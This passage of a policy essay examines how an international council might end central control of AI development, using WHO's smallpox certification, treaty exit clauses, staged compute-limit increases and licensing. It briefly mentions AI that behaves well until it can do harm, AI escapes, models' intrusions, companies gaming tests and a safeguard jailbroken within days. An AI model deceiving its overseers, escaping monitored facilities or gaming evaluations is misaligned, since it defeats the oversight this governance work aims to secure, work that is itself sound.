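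The council could more easily copy the checks WHO ran on its own searchers. If AI companies promptly noticed and reported minor incidents, that would be some evidence that they would also notice serious ones, just as finding chickenpox was evidence that searchers would also find smallpox. Anthropic's late discovery of its own models' intrusions is discouraging. Planted flaws could also show whether auditors were looking properly, as scarred children did for WHO's searchers.

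Rewards for reporting would be harder to use for AI than for smallpox. A $1,000 reward was a lot of money to a village health worker, but an AI engineer who reported a secret training run might lose shares worth millions. A laboratory could also confirm smallpox from a specimen, whereas investigators might struggle to tell a real AI incident from a staged one.

The rule that limited WHO's commissions to two conclusions does not depend on biology, so a council that refused to end control could likewise be required to list the evidence that would change its mind. That would make it harder for the project to keep power through endless vague doubts. However, the council might not know what evidence to ask for. A commission could tell a country to search one more province, but nobody can yet list the tests that would show that unsupervised AI was safe enough.

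Inspectors could come closest to the kind of proof WHO had for smallpox on the narrower question of whether anyone is secretly running a very large data centre. Such a site needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which limits the number of places to search. If inspectors found no secret sites, that would be good evidence that developers were obeying the limits on large training runs, but it would not show what would happen if those limits ended.

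## Ending control in steps

WHO could declare smallpox eradicated in one announcement because the virus had either stopped spreading or not. The danger from AI depends on who is building it, how capable it is and what rules still apply. The applicants want one finding to cover all of this for ten years. If the council instead loosened control in steps, it would need evidence only for the next step, and it could stop if something went wrong.

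### What smaller steps would gain

Suppose the council estimates a 5% chance that unsupervised AI would cause a catastrophe. If it ends control all at once, the risk is 5%. It could instead let a few outside developers train larger models for two years. If the danger is real, this trial has an 80% chance of producing a warning that everyone survives, a 4% chance of causing the catastrophe itself, and a 16% chance of revealing nothing. If the council restores control after a warning and otherwise ends it, the total risk is 0.05 × (0.04 + 0.16), or 1%.

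Most of this gain disappears if warnings are rare or the council ignores them. If the trial had only a 20% chance of producing a warning and a 76% chance of revealing nothing, the total risk would be 4%. If warnings were as likely as before but the council acted on only half of them, the total risk would be 3%. An AI that behaved well until it had a good opportunity to do harm might give no warning, in which case loosening control slowly would mainly postpone the catastrophe.

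A trial would also show how outside developers behave once they have more freedom, which the council cannot learn from the project's own record.

### How earlier treaties ended

Finke looked for exit criteria in eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most deal instead with a country that wants to leave while the problem remains.

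The treaties that ended did so for other reasons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and after a minimum term any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build the defences that the treaty prohibited. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired after ten years and a five-year extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members made it permanent.

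People drafting an AI treaty therefore have no existing clause to copy. Nuclear treaties may lack one partly because nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe, so the treaties didn't need to plan for that. Most supporters of central control of AI, however, hope that AI will become safe.

### Four tests for an exit condition

Finke assumes a treaty that caps the computation used to train a model, and considers what should have to happen before its members raise the cap. He judges each possible condition by four tests:

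- Accuracy: whether meeting the condition would mean that the risk had really fallen, even if people tried to manipulate the result.
- Verifiability: whether all the members could tell that someone had met it.
- Sovereignty: how free each country would remain to change its mind and leave.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives his ratings.

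| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
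| Conditions that a new body will write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Rating the accuracy of an incident count as medium seems generous, because Finke doubts that a period with few or no incidents under strict limits would show that AI was safe without them. The condition also could not require zero incidents, since one database he cites recorded 370 in 2025.

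Only progress in safety research and defences rates high for accuracy, but someone would have to define it. Finke describes a safeguard against harmful requests that was tested for about 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the test was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had made the original result its exit condition, its members would have raised the cap because of a safeguard that failed in public testing.

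### Exit terms in three proposals

Finke recommends that the treaty end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to studying damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on specific limits. Unlike that convention, the AI treaty would impose limits from the start and leave only the exit conditions for later.

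A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long.

This plan protects well against entrenchment, but it gives any member that wants the limits to end a strong bargaining position, because that member only has to reject every proposal until time runs out. In the earlier example, where the risk started at 10% and fell by about 26% a year, the risk would still be 2.2% after five years and 1.2% after seven. Finke suggests that agreement from some members could be enough, which would make it harder for one member to block every proposal.

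Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default, a treaty with no end date that its members would review every three years. Relaxing the limits would require consensus on an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in place forever. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack its facilities.

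The draft treaty contains no exit criteria, but Scher and colleagues suggest some in their accompanying paper:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

They add that world leaders might also want progress on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. The research record would be weaker evidence than it seems, because it would cover only models below the treaty's cap. The last condition would replace one form of central control with another. Even if governments met all four conditions, someone would still have to decide when the global project should end.

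The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and stop training new models. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules that required companies to publish their algorithms. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, and all of them would then advance slowly together.

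Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the story, but that date is not a deadline. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. It could therefore last as long as Scher and colleagues' treaty, but with the technology spread among many companies, no single project could entrench itself.

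### Approving each advance separately

Carlsmith prefers green-lighting, in which a developer that passes one safety test must still take the next, and nobody declares the problem solved. AI companies' safety policies already work somewhat like this. He also thinks governments are more likely to accept restraint if it comes with a serious plan for letting development continue.

This fits the available evidence much better than the applicants' claim does, because each safety case would cover one model, its developer and its safeguards.

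Approving steps one at a time lets small risks add up. Suppose a regulator approves any step whose risk of catastrophe is no more than 1 in 1,000. If 20 developers each take ten steps at that limit, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000, the regulator would have to limit each step to about 1 in 200,000. The founding document should therefore set a limit on total risk, and the regulator should subtract the risk of each approved step from that limit.

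The AI Futures Project accepts that well-run risk-based regulation would be ideal, because developers could move faster when they had a strong safety case. But it worries that risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check such a cap by counting chips, without resolving disputes about alignment, but it restricts all developers equally, however safe they are.

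A regulator could combine the two methods by requiring a safety case for each step and capping computation in case it misjudges one. It could also use the waiting period that Amodei proposes. According to the passage Lifland quotes, a qualified agency could later make this period much longer, which would give evaluators more time after a worrying result.

### Judging a rival's safety case

Companies can show their secrets to a domestic regulator that does not compete with them, but Carlsmith warns that inspectors from a rival country might pass those secrets to their own government.

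A leak would also help anyone running a secret project. At the rate of progress that Carlsmith uses, a project with 1% of the leader's computing power would take about four and a half years to catch up. If it obtained algorithms worth 16 months of progress from a leaked safety case, it would need only about three years, so the inspections would have shortened the time for which the limits could work.

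Plan A avoids the problem by making AI research public. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the deal is meant to give both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other is racing ahead. Outside scientists could also check the safety cases. But the leading country would have to give up its advantage in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects its national security officials to find that very hard to accept.

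Nobody could take the algorithms back if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that more and more companies and countries would accumulate chips and software during the pause. A defector could use all the banned techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Fear of this could tempt others to defect first.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends the plan, also describes a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than secret projects. It recommends preparing to bring computing back under control through what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". If each side could destroy the other's data centres, neither could expect to gain much by breaking the deal. That might work while dangerous systems still needed large data centres, but better algorithms would gradually weaken the threat.

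Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as a possible compromise. For example, an AI in a sealed facility could read the secret safety case, report only whether it met the standard, and then be erased. Both countries would have to trust this AI, so they would first need a reliable way to test it.

### Ending the monopoly but keeping the safety rules

Central control may combine a monopoly, which lets only one project build the most advanced AI, with safety rules about testing, security and reporting. The council could end the monopoly while keeping the rules. To do so, it would need evidence that several supervised developers would be safe enough. This is a much weaker claim than that the world could withstand unsupervised developers.

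Much of the danger of entrenchment comes from the monopoly, so ending the monopoly first could justify keeping the safety rules longer. In the earlier example, cutting the annual risk of entrenchment from 0.5% to 0.1% justified more than five extra years of control.

Aviation regulators do not build aircraft, but they approve them and can stop them from flying. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. China did so before the United States, Boeing's home country. Boeing owned the design throughout, but the American regulator kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, until the company had changed the design.

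The same case shows how certification can fail. The regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and a regulator with fewer AI experts than the companies would be tempted to do the same. Grounding works because an aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to be dangerous there, but a country that refused to license a foreign AI could still be harmed if that AI escaped.

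If the project's managers became the new regulator, they would judge competitors while owning the most advanced models. The council could avoid this by giving a separate body the power of approval and making the project apply for a licence like everyone else.

### From reversible to irreversible steps

The council should begin with the steps that are easiest to undo. The table gives one possible order.

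| Step | Main evidence needed | What should restore the limits | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the computing limit for outside developers | Tests of systems at the new level, and inspectors able to find large data centres | A dangerous ability or a serious escape at the new level | Developers prepare in advance and rush |
| License several developers to build the most advanced AI | A safety case from each that survives outside examination | A serious incident, or hidden evidence | Companies game the tests, or the licences stay provisional forever |
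| Allow developers to release models openly | Evidence that society could withstand the model with its safeguards removed | The same warnings, but they can stop only future releases | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

A single project could raise the limit for outsiders to a level it had passed two years earlier. It would have tested systems at that level thoroughly, though outsiders might train theirs differently. Under a treaty that capped all developers, nobody would have that experience, so one closely monitored developer could be allowed to exceed the cap before the others.

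The increases should be small. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, raising the limit tenfold is equivalent to about two years of progress, and doubling it to less than eight months. The council could double the limit, wait for test results and then double it again. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would take about seven doublings. If something went wrong, inspectors could stop new training runs. They could also delete the new models, provided the models had stayed in monitored facilities.

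Developers would still have a reason to rush. Finke points out that if they were confident a treaty would expire, they could spend its last years preparing to expand. Lobbyists who knew the date would also know when to press governments. Developers would have less to gain from stockpiling chips before several small increases, each dependent on the results of the last, than before one large increase on a fixed date.

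The council would have to define its triggers before anyone had money at stake in the result. IFP, an American think tank, suggests something similar for AI that automates AI research. Regulators would specify dangerous activities and thresholds in advance, and developers who crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safety research or new applications. For central control, crossing a threshold could automatically restore the old computing limit.

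An automatic trigger would sometimes produce false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 40%. The trigger should therefore suspend the new freedoms for a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, while inspectors investigate. The council would not have to prove the danger before acting, but it would have to justify keeping the limits after the 90 days.

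Licensing several developers would be harder to undo. By the time a problem appeared, they might have investors, employees and millions of customers who would lose out if the developers had to stop. Engineers would also still know a company's methods after it closed. Licences could state that the regulator may suspend them without compensation, though this would deter some investors.

The companies would also learn what the regulator tested and train their models to pass. To make this harder, the regulator could keep some tests secret, change them often, and plant flaws to check whether auditors found them. If it discovered that a company had hidden incidents from it, it could suspend that company's licence without shutting down the other companies.

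A council that wanted to keep its power could keep granting one-year licences and never move to the next step. It would seem to be loosening control while every developer still needed its permission. The founding document could set a date for each decision and require the council to list the missing evidence whenever it refused to move on, as WHO's commissions had to. It could also require a larger majority for each delay. However, fixed dates could still conflict with a strict limit on risk.

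Open release should come last because anyone can copy a published model, remove its safeguards and train it further. Evaluators would first have to test what people trying to cause harm could do with the model, with no safeguards and the best available tools. Evidence about how ordinary customers use it would not be enough. Even after such testing, the model might become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that new ways of prompting an old model could make it perform much better.

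The council could reduce this danger by allowing open release only of models that licensed developers had already offered to the public for several years. A developer that expected the limits to return might publish a newer model while it still could. The council should therefore suspend open releases as soon as it begins any investigation that might restore the limits, before it announces what it is investigating.
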